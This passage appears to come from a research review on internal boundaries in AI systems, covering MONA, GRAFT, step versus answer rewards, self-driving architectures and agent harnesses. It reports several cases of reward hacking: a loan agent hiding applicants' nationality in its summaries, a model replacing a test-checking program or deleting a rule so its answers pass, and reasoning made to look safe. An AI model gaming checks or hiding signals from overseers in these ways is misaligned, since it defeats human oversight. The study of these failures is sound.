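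The loan environment comes close to the matched test that the Sokoban studies lacked. The summary works like a text interface between a component that describes the application and one that decides. The describing component is supposed to leave out nationality, which conflicts with getting the highest score. When credit for the decision reached the summary, the summary increased the score at the expense of that requirement. When the researchers blocked this credit, it didn't. The network, interface and rewards were the same in both cases, and the experiment measured both behaviour and performance, so it is the closest direct test so far of the agency claim and the cost claim together.

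The result supports a narrow form of the agency claim, that credit for a final outcome can make an earlier step work toward that outcome even when this defeats the step's own purpose. It doesn't show that the model had a goal, because two steps leave little room for planning and the model may just have learned to write more critically about English applicants. The same network wrote the summary and made the decision under both methods, so shared parameters alone did not cause the problem. This fits Demski's view that credit across time matters a great deal.

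This can happen even when the two steps don't learn together. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. No credit came from the agent's own later decision, but the agent still learned to signal nationality, this time through a tone that influenced the frozen copy. Developers who freeze subagents and reward an orchestrator for the final result, as the Kimi Team did, could face the same problem. The safety benefit depends on keeping the outcome out of the credit for the earlier step, which training the components separately does not guarantee.

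Giving agents credit across several steps doesn't always make them coordinate, either. In an auction environment that the researchers left out of the main results, two agents bid against each other repeatedly. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this in various ways, including hiding their spending limits in their opening bids, but eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the training setup, so this is weak evidence.

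MONA also can't remove goals that come from other sources. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might reason about its goals while it works and choose a single action that commits it to pursuing them later. Training would not reward this, but it might select, for other reasons, a model that does it anyway. This is again the worry about inner optimizers, which experiments with two-step tasks can't settle.

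### When the overseer's foresight is weak

The approval in the language-model experiments was crude. One overseer ignored how much of the problem the tests covered, and the other checked only for nationality. Crude approval was enough because the tasks had just two steps and the last step earned its own reward.

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added random errors to the approval and varied the agent's horizon, which is how many steps ahead it received credit for. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step was enough. As the errors grew, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but too long a horizon brought the hack back. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon just to finish the task, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very inaccurate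 approval.

If the agent had to use more boxes to block the camera, the hack took more steps, so the researchers could safely extend the horizon. Developers of real systems won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess conservatively.

Safety also depends on how the overseer forms its estimates. The safest option is for people to approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive option, since people can recognize many good plans that they could not carry out. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the whole attempt run and approves actions according to the result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. With a prediction market, an intermediate option, traders in the loan example could notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high score and bid up the summary. The overseer would then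 reward the hack without knowing about it.

A reader of the blog post worried that overseers who never see consequences would train an agent that impresses them but can't do anything useful. A reply gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant. The overseer might approve a click on the menu by mistake, but would then approve going back and clicking the booking link, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. The reply also suggested showing the overseer the immediate effect of each action, such as the page a click opens.

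Heath replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers that learned from examples. The classifiers estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to lead to the hack, and the reward was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack. Its training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and most settings had only one run. The result therefore can't show whether the overseer was too weak or the training too short, and it is weak evidence of how much the boundary itself reduces performance.

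### The cost of short-sighted training

The size of MONA's alignment tax depends on which score is used. MONA scored worse on the training reward in all three environments. The gap in the loan task was close to 0.6, and more computation could not close it unless the agent used the applicant's nationality. Measured by what the designers wanted, the tax was negative in the programming and grid tasks, and MONA's loan agent scored about as well as it could without breaking the rule. More computation would not have helped the ordinary programming agent catch up, because further training only made its hack more consistent.

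A negative tax is not surprising, because the researchers built these environments so that ordinary training would go wrong. Where the reward is reliable, blocking later credit can only remove information. In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have trouble finding such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues expected this kind of loss in performance and advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could still mostly detect and fix.

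They also prove that this loss of performance is avoidable. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible agent would go on to earn, choosing the best single step each time gives optimal behaviour. If it equals the future reward that a particular expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as that expert. In principle, then, any loss comes from the limits of the overseer's foresight, not from the block itself.

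But an overseer with perfect foresight would already know the value of every move, and developers would hardly need to train an agent. In practice the two sources of the tax are hard to separate, because the boundary makes the system depend on what its overseer can foresee. Good foresight also takes work. The researchers suggest that approving important decisions could involve whole research projects, and a full measure of the tax would have to include them.

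### Confining unwanted behaviour to removable parts

Developers can also put the boundary inside the network. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, propose a method called GRAFT. It freezes a trained language model and adds two small sets of new neurons, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter. Both are active while the model practises, and a monitor flags some of the attempts that contain hacks. Both adapters learn from unflagged attempts, but only the forget adapter learns from flagged ones, with a gradient twice as large. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

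The monitor therefore decides where the network learns something, but doesn't change the reward. This matters because a model that loses reward for flagged hacks may learn hacks that the monitor misses. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into a target value and return its answer with a program that checks it. The monitor flagged attempts that replaced the checking program with one that always passes, but missed those that deleted the rule that each number may appear only once. When flagged attempts were penalized, the model stopped replacing the program but deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts.

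With GRAFT, the model replaced the checking program in up to 38% of attempts before the researchers deleted the forget adapter. After that, it almost never cheated in any form. On a version of the task that left no room for cheating, it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. In a control experiment without the block, both adapters learned from every attempt, and the researchers still deleted one of them. The resulting model cheated in roughly 22% of its attempts and solved about as many problems as the GRAFT model, so blocking the signal did not clearly reduce performance on this task.

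On six small tasks with a model of 135 million parameters, GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method tested, but its task scores were often lower than those of a simple penalty. The boundary itself may be responsible, because the model can learn a useful skill partly in the forget adapter and lose it when the developers delete that adapter. In some tasks the model also began to produce only hacks during training, which left no honest attempts to reinforce.

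Ward and colleagues also train the model part of the time with only the retain adapter active, to prepare it to work without the forget adapter. Without these rounds, scores fell to nearly zero on two of the six tasks and below the untrained model's on a third. On the number task, leaving them out made no significant difference. The second measure of the tax, extra computation, includes these rounds.

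The researchers also tested a version of GRAFT that learns from recorded attempts. They trained Qwen3-32B on recordings of coding agents, half of which contained hacks. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings cheated on about 30% of the tasks. Both models found about the same number of correct solutions. Without that prompt, most methods rarely cheated, and the version that let both adapters learn from everything solved more tasks than GRAFT. Each method had only one training run and was tested on 99 tasks, so small differences mean little.

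These results count against the idea that a single shared reward must turn a network into an indivisible agent. The two adapters worked together throughout training and shared the reward, but the researchers could remove most of the hacking by removing one adapter, and still keep much of the useful skill. However, they had to direct the training signal deliberately, and a hack that differs enough from the flagged ones could still end up in the part they keep.

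Neither MONA nor GRAFT measures how much performance its method loses across several model sizes on the same task. GRAFT tests models from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, but uses different tasks for each size. MONA uses only Gemini 1.5 Flash in its language-model tests. If models grow while their overseers stay the same, MONA should reduce performance more, because the overseers will be able to foresee a smaller share of the good strategies. Better overseers could offset this.

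### Rewards for steps and rewards for answers

Rewarding a model for each good step of its reasoning creates a boundary only if developers also stop later results from counting toward earlier steps. The ordinary agents in the MONA experiments had step rewards too, but they hacked because the reward for the last step also counted toward the first.

Early results suggested that rewarding each reasoning step improves both safety and performance. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained verifiers, models that judge solutions to mathematics problems. They trained some on whether the final answer was right, which counted a lucky guess after bad reasoning as a success, and others on people's checks of every step. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a survey of such techniques, training on steps improved performance by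 about 8%.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes the result as a "negative alignment tax" because the safer method also improved performance, though it required people to check the steps by hand. The paper argues that the method is safer because people can endorse each step directly instead of relying on the answer as a sign of good reasoning. It leaves open whether the result holds outside mathematics. The experiment tested how well the verifiers judged solutions, but not what happens when a model trains against such a verifier for a long time.

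DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, met that problem when it trained its reasoning model R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the company's reported reasons for abandoning step rewards early in the project. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. Using another model as the grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", according to the company's report, and the grader also needs retraining. For R1-Zero, the first version, DeepSeek used fixed rules that checked the answer and the format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report itself, describes hacking of a different learned grader, which scored helpfulness. The model's scores from that grader rose while its complex reasoning got worse.

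A common formula shows how hacking of step rewards can arise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives step *t* the reward

$$r_t=\log q_t$$

where *q*ₜ is the grader's probability that the step is correct. If a familiar-sounding but wrong step gets a probability of 0.95, it earns −0.05. An unusual but valid step with a probability of 0.5 earns −0.69. Training then favours the wrong step unless the reward for the final answer outweighs the difference. And since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, a model can also raise its total by writing fewer steps.

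DeepSeek's reasons are about the grader's quality and the resources it needs. They don't show that training on correct steps makes a model worse, and the theorems on reasoning chains suggest that correct steps can save a lot of data. The OpenAI and DeepSeek results are compatible because OpenAI used careful human labels to help train a good grader of finished solutions, while DeepSeek found that a learned grader of steps was a poor target for a model trained against it for a long time.

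In 2026, the choice depends mostly on whether software can check the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming, make step rewards unnecessary, but that rewards for results alone may not be enough in creative writing. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) still counts step-level graders as more effective for improving reasoning, though harder to build. Other researchers combine the two. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses a weighted sum,

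$$R=\lambda R_{\text{steps}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{answer}}$$

and notes that rewarding only answers often leaves the reasoning brittle or inconsistent. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise treats step rewards as useful, and asks how to add them without losing the reliability of checked answers.

Training can affect a model's reasoning steps even when they aren't graded. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that a model trained only to produce safe-looking outputs can also learn to make its written reasoning look safe, which makes that reasoning less useful as a check.

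## Driving software and language-model agents in use

Companies that sell AI systems also have to decide where to keep internal boundaries, and they face pressures that are absent from experiments. A self-driving car has to react within a fraction of a second using a computer that fits in the car, and its maker has to persuade regulators that the car is safe. A language-model agent has to work with software made for human users.

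### Driving with one network or many parts

Older driving software works in stages. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Agarwal, who directs onboard autonomy at General Motors, writes in *Compound AI* (2026) that this design needs relatively little data and lets engineers test each stage separately, but copes poorly with new places and rare situations. The number of modules also tends to grow. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that the industry once had one module for pedestrians, another for cars and another for noticing that a light had turned green, and that such systems became impossible to maintain at scale.

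Tesla replaced the chain with a single network in version 12 of its driving software. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, describes a network that takes in camera video, navigation data, sound and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, had earlier written that gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs" (quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). He estimates that half a minute of input comes to roughly two billion tokens, which the network has to reduce to two. The network could easily learn a false connection, such as braking because tree branches are moving. To prevent this, Tesla uses a very large amount of driving data from its customers' cars.

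Elluswamy gives two main reasons for this design. One is that engineers can't write down everything people want from a driver. For example, a good driver goes around a large puddle covering the lane if the oncoming lane is clearly empty, and driving is full of such small judgments. The other is that fixed interfaces between stages lose information, including how uncertain each stage is. Only the second reason is an argument against internal boundaries, because a separately trained planner could also learn from human drivers how to handle puddles, as long as its input included them.

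The British company Wayve also trains one large network for the whole task. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, gives a commercial reason in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve sells to many carmakers, and one network that adapts to each spreads the development cost. But Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", about which little is public. The article suggests that Wayve and Tesla play down the divisions in their systems because investors like the idea of a single network.

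Mobileye keeps the most boundaries. According to the company's *Compound AI* (2025), its engineers develop perception, planning and actuation independently, use several kinds of sensors as backups for each other, and write the core safety rules by hand. Mobileye's *Autonomous Decisions* disputes that this approach is old and end-to-end learning is new, since the end-to-end driving project ALVINN dates from 1989.

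Mobileye's planner still learns from practice in simulation. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a simulator that places cars, buses and pedestrians on real road layouts, where they learn by playing against each other for billions of simulated hours. The simulator represents what the sensors would detect, not the images, so this practice can't adjust the networks that interpret images. A planner can therefore learn from the consequences of its actions without any training signal crossing the boundary between it and perception.

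### Readable outputs beside the main channel

General Motors and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have chosen a middle design. The training signal passes through the whole system, but the system also produces outputs that people and other software can check.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system with three large components. An encoder combines camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distances with laser pulses) and reacts quickly. A vision-language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes more slowly. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car. The components pass each other learned vectors, and training adjusts all three based on the error in the final output. The system also produces a compact description of the objects in the scene, their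 attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses this description to check the driving, run simulations efficiently and compute rewards for training.

Neither company has published its loss function, but a simple version of such training would minimize

$$L = L_{\text{path}} + \lambda L_{\text{objects}}$$

where *L*_path is the error in the planned path, *L*_objects is the error in the list of objects compared with correct labels, and *λ* sets how much the list matters. Both errors adjust the encoder. The labels give the list a reason to keep its ordinary meaning, which the planner's inputs in the depot example lacked. Meanwhile, the path error can teach the encoder to put anything useful into the vectors.

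The planner in the older chain received only the list, but in Agarwal's design it receives both the list and the vectors. If the list leaves out a cyclist whom the vectors represent, the car may swerve correctly while an engineer reading the list can't see why. Or the list may include the cyclist, and the planner may not use that entry. The list shows what the system can report about the scene, which may differ from what determined the path.

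Tesla's readable outputs have the same weakness. Elluswamy says the network can also predict vehicles, traffic lights and road edges, and produce a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and a description in words. If the car parks too close to another, engineers can check the reconstruction to see whether the network misjudged the distance. Elluswamy calls these outputs reasoning traces and thinks they allow guarantees about rare situations, but they could do so only if the driving depends on them. Researchers could test this as in the Sokoban studies, by changing what the network represents and checking whether the car's path changes.

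A separate check can block a proposed path without showing how the driving system chose it. Waymo has a validation layer that compares each proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws and blocks paths that violate either. Agarwal includes similar guardrails in his design but considers them insufficient for a pure end-to-end network, which would still be hard to inspect and validate.

The value of a veto depends on where its information comes from. In Waymo's system, the decoder that generates the path also produces signals for validating it, although Waymo calls the validation layer independent. Waymo has not published how much of the layer's information comes from elsewhere. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, a check that relies on that encoder will probably miss the pedestrian too. Such shared failures could violate the near-independence that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua had to assume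 in their theorem. Waymo also built an automated critic so that the driving model would not evaluate its own output, but the driver, the critic and the simulator all start from the same underlying model and may share its flaws.

Agarwal suggests using the perception outputs during reinforcement learning, for instance to penalize collisions. If the training signal from that penalty reached the part that lists objects, the system could reduce the penalty by leaving an object off the list, much as the loan agent learned to slant its summaries. Accurate labels would work against this, and a stop-gradient would keep the signal from reaching that part directly.

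| Company | Training signal through the whole | Readable outputs | Separate check on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | yes | extra outputs for debugging | none described; two copies of the network compare results |
| Wayve | yes | not described | a "safety expert", with few public details |
| Waymo | yes | objects, attributes, road layout | yes |
| General Motors | yes | tracked objects and maps | yes |
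| Mobileye | no, parts developed independently | yes, between stages | yes, hand-written rules |

Mobileye and General Motors both call their design "compound AI", but only General Motors trains across the boundaries. The phrase "end-to-end" causes similar confusion. Understanding AI reports that Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo told an interviewer the phrase describes how engineers train a system, not how they divide it. He also said there was no consensus yet on whether the system should be one component.

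Waymo's split between fast and slow components also improves performance. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that milliseconds matter when something appears from behind a parked car, and large language models respond slowly and judge distances poorly. The fast component handles such cases while the slow one analyzes the scene. Mobileye uses a similar split, in which the slow model provides guidance to the planner but never produces a path. On a computer of fixed size, separating fast and slow components can help performance more than the resulting loss of information hurts it.

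### Comparing driving systems

Research comparisons from 2023 gave mixed results. UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, combines tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning in one network. In an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes, the planner had the fewest collisions when it trained together with all the other tasks. This supports training with intermediate targets, but the versions differed in which tasks they included, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of letting the gradient through. It also compared planned paths with recorded drives, in which other cars never react to the planned path.

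The winning entry in the 2023 nuPlan planning challenge relied on hand-written rules to drive. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues describe it in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. Their planner followed the lane, adjusted its speed to the car ahead, simulated several variations and chose the best. They added a small learned part to predict the path further ahead. It helped the planner match recorded human driving but hardly affected how well the simulated car drove. The organizers gave every entry a list of objects and a map, so all the planners had the same boundary between perception and planning, and the contest couldn't show what a planner would gain from camera images.

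The result also showed that closed-loop tests, in which the simulated world responds to the car, are important. Waymo considers replayed recordings insufficient because the surrounding traffic behaves the same whether or not the car brakes. Tesla trains a second network to predict what the cameras would show after each action, then runs the two networks together. Elluswamy shows a newer version giving more room to a pedestrian whom an older version had passed too closely. Both companies publish examples from these simulators, but neither publishes a comparison of the same system with and without a boundary.

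Newer research models mix the designs further. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that compresses the features from several cameras into a small set of vectors, and reports that this greatly reduces computation without reducing accuracy. One part of the model proposes paths, and another gives each path separate, readable scores for qualities such as safety and efficiency. So even in an end-to-end model, a narrow channel need not reduce performance if training determines what goes through it. But the vectors in the channel aren't readable, and the scores show only how the model rates a path.

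Safety records on real roads are harder to compare. Waymo reported in 2025, after more than 100 million miles without a human driver, that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Elluswamy says, based on ten billion miles, that driving with Tesla's software is twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually. Both figures come from the companies. For most of Tesla's miles, a person at the wheel could take over, so Tesla's figure describes the person and the software together. People may also choose to use the software on easier roads.

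Waymo's and Tesla's systems differ in much more than their internal boundaries. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, and operate in selected cities. Tesla's cars use cameras, and customers drive them nearly everywhere. Elluswamy reports that the software worked in China before Tesla had any Chinese training data, which would be impressive generalization, but a few chosen videos can't show how often the software fails. If Waymo has the better safety record, the cause could be the lidar, the maps, the validation layer or the choice of cities.

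Even a very long record leaves rare failures uncertain. If some kind of failure has not happened in *n* miles, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

per mile. For 200 million miles, that is one failure every 67 million miles. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, stresses the cost of such failures in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). A car can't undo a mistake the way a chatbot can refresh a page. Thirumalai was also criticizing competitors that rely on a single network.

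Regulators haven't settled the matter either. Elluswamy says Tesla convinced authorities in the Netherlands, Estonia and Lithuania that its software was safe enough for customers' cars, which suggests that a company can satisfy a regulator for that use without keeping the older chain of separate stages. Tesla also operates robotaxis with nobody at the wheel in Austin, Houston and Dallas. In London, Wayve's service with Uber still has a licensed driver aboard every trip, according to Futurum's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London's Roads*. Futurum's analysts regard the driver as a way to build trust, so the driver's presence isn't clear evidence of a technical weakness.

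None of these differences determines whether a car is agentic. In one of Elluswamy's examples, Tesla's network recognizes that a road is blocked and that the car needs a different route. In one of Waymo's, the vision-language model detects a burning vehicle and sends a signal that prompts the car to turn around or go another way. Both cars pursue a destination and adjust to an obstacle in much the same way, although Waymo's design passes a signal between components at that point and Tesla's is a single network. A Mobileye car with independently developed parts also heads for its destination.

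### From fixed workflows to trained agents

Language-model agents began as loosely joined parts. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes an early pattern called ReAct. In this pattern, a harness sends the model a goal, a list of tools and the results so far. The model writes its reasoning and names an action, such as a web search. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until a stopping rule ends the loop.

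Suppose someone asks a system that pairs a language model with a search tool for the population of a town, and the search returns a different town with the same name. The model can detect the error and search again with the region's name added, which is enough to make the system agentic. Even a model trained only to predict text can do this, because the instructions, code and corrections in that text record how people reach goals.

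For harder tasks, developers added more structure. Early teams of models had fixed roles, such as a manager and its workers or the two sides of a debate. More recent systems let one model, the orchestrator, decide which subagents to create. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this on 400 problems of eight kinds. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer by itself, so it had to assign the work to subagents from a pool of models from several companies.

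With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the orchestrator, the team averaged 33.1 points, compared with 23.8 for Haiku alone and 24.4 for the best single model in the pool. The models came from different companies, were not trained together for this team, and communicated in text. The team probably used more computation than a single model, so the gain may not come entirely from cooperation. The result still shows that people can assemble a capable agent from parts without optimizing across the boundaries between them. With the best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, the team averaged 50.5. Combining the subagents' results was usually the hardest part of the job.

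Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on whole tasks with tools, such as editing files and running programs over many steps. The clearest public account of training a team of agents this way comes from Moonshot, which trained Kimi K2.5's orchestrator while keeping its subagents frozen. According to company figures reported in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), K2.5 could coordinate up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps, and its successor K2.6 up to 300 subagents over 4,000 steps. These figures don't measure how much the training improved the team.

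Zhang divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to create a subagent, which agent to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. Among 84 works up to May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement learning method aimed explicitly at the decision to stop. A model could still learn indirectly when to stop if developers reward the final result and let the model end the attempt.

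### Control inside and outside the model

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* names the boundary between a learned model and its harness after Descartes' division between mind and body. It defines the boundary by where control resides while the system runs. In a strongly divided system, the model has information about its permissions or stopping rules only if the harness writes them into its input.

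This is why the paper treats training as a separate matter. A developer could take a model that has learned only to predict text, put it in a harness and get a system with this boundary. If the developer then trained the model by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks and put it back in the same harness, the boundary would not move, because the same program would still hold the permissions and run the tools.

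But the training can change how much the harness controls in practice. Say the harness allows ten attempts at a failing test. A model without that training might repeat the same mistake until it reaches the limit. A trained model might change its method after two attempts, or give up after three and report the problem. The limit of ten still applies but no longer determines when the work ends. Control over choosing tools, recovering from errors and stopping can therefore move into the model without any change to the interface.

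Keeping control in the harness has drawbacks. Small changes in the wording of a prompt or the format of a tool can change behaviour a great deal, and a poor harness can hide abilities that suddenly appear after a small fix. The text a model passes to the harness can also be less informative than it looks, because the model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its actions. But control in the harness also lets developers record every action, restrict tools and run code in a closed environment without retraining the model.

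The paper sets this design between two others. In the first, which Drexler proposed, people keep control of action and use AI only for services such as planning and checking, but they may follow bad advice or stop paying attention. In the second, a system learns most of the control from the consequences of its actions, which might make it more robust but would leave fewer places for people to intervene. The paper predicts a drift toward the second design unless people deliberately resist it. Rewarding results also encourages models to exploit gaps in the harness's checks, so restrictions on tools remain useful but can't replace training a model to have the right aims.

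This gives the agency claim some support, but it makes training on outcomes the cause and not the removal of an interface.

### A test of how much harness an agent needs

If control does move into models in this way, models with enough training in tool use should be able to do without parts of the harness. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested this on machine learning competitions. Their main benchmark, MLE-bench, uses past contests from the website Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if it scores high enough compared with the human entrants. They kept the model, hardware and time limit the same and changed only the harness. Most tests used GLM 5.2, an open model.

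The study first compared a model that could only write a complete program and receive error messages with one that could read files, run commands and fix its own code. Both had six hours. Access to files and commands made the largest difference in the study. It let more information pass between the model and its computer without any new training.

The agent then had 24 hours and four ways to search for better solutions. It could always improve its latest attempt or its best one, balance promising attempts against neglected ones, or start from nothing each time. The largest difference between any two methods was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6, so chance could explain it.

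They then removed the imposed search. In a setup they call Malena, one agent worked in a single session for the full 24 hours and decided for itself what to try. It won medals significantly more often than the agents with imposed searches. It was also better at picking its best submission. The one it chose ranked on average 1.9 percentile points below its best, compared with 6.8 points for independent attempts.

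Finally they added other agents. These are the results on 14 contests:

| Setup | Medals with the agent's chosen submission | Medals with its best submission |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One session that can create subagents | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three separate sessions | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three sessions that can send each other messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

The separate sessions did much better than those that could exchange messages, and the confidence intervals for the two groups' chosen submissions don't overlap. Removing a boundary therefore reduced performance here. The model's developers presumably hadn't trained it to use this message tool, so training might change the result. Brilliantov and colleagues leave more sophisticated coordination to future work.

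The simple agent also compared well with four harnesses that other researchers had built for this kind of work. With GLM 5.2 on 30 contests, it won medals in 62.5%, compared with 47.1% for the best of the others. On NatureBench, a set of open scientific problems, it beat the best published result on 21.7% of tasks with GLM 5.2, compared with 17.5% for the AiScientist harness. With Kimi K3, the two were effectively tied, with AiScientist at 27.1% and the simple agent at 26.7%.

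An elaborate harness did better on average only with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, and even there the confidence intervals for medals overlapped. This result and the records of the agents' work both fit the idea that a harness supplies abilities a weaker model lacks. In the simple harness, the strong models built one general program and spent the rest of the session refining it. They kept trying unusual techniques but focused more on the score toward the end. They organized their own search, though not in the way the elaborate harnesses prescribe.

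The study doesn't show that reinforcement learning moved these abilities into the models, because the researchers didn't train any models. Strong models also have more parameters and better data. The finished DeepSeek V4 models gained more from access to files and commands than their preview versions did. This hints that later training matters, but the versions may differ in several ways.

The study also didn't let the agent decide when to stop. Whenever the agent ended its turn before the time was up, the harness prompted it to continue. The experiment therefore supports the account of how control moves for decisions about what to try, but doesn't test it for decisions about when to finish.

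The parts of the harness that became unnecessary were those that told the model how to search, which matters for the cost claim. The harness still limited the time and hardware and hid the test scores, and the study didn't measure the effect of such limits. Running the language model also cost more for the simple agent, at a modelled $12.12 per task against $1.95 for AiScientist, because the agent kept rereading its long session. Renting the other hardware cost more than either.

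### Inferring causes from products

Several companies that make driving software have moved to fewer, larger networks but kept a separate check on the output, while Mobileye still develops the parts of its system independently. Language-model agents still use text interfaces and harnesses, even though models have improved. The survival of these designs in products is good evidence that competition doesn't quickly eliminate every internal boundary.

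We can't tell from a design's survival why it works, though. Companies choose designs partly for cost, speed, legal and marketing reasons. A boundary might survive because customers trust it, even if it slightly reduces performance. A harmful tendency could also survive for years if it appeared only in very rare situations.

Inferring what made a product agentic is harder still. When a company releases a new version, it often changes the network, training data, rewards and harness together, and it may keep the details secret. Zhang notes that the public documents on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describe agents working in parallel, but not whether the companies trained them to coordinate. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* adds that companies increasingly sell a model and its harness as one product. Users then see a single agent, although the boundary between the model and the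 harness is still there.

Developers could provide much better evidence from systems they already have. They could run versions of a model from before and after training on whole tasks in the same harness, let each version decide when to stop, and publish how often each one plans ahead, changes its approach and gets around restrictions. The boundary would be the same for both, so any difference would have to come from the training.
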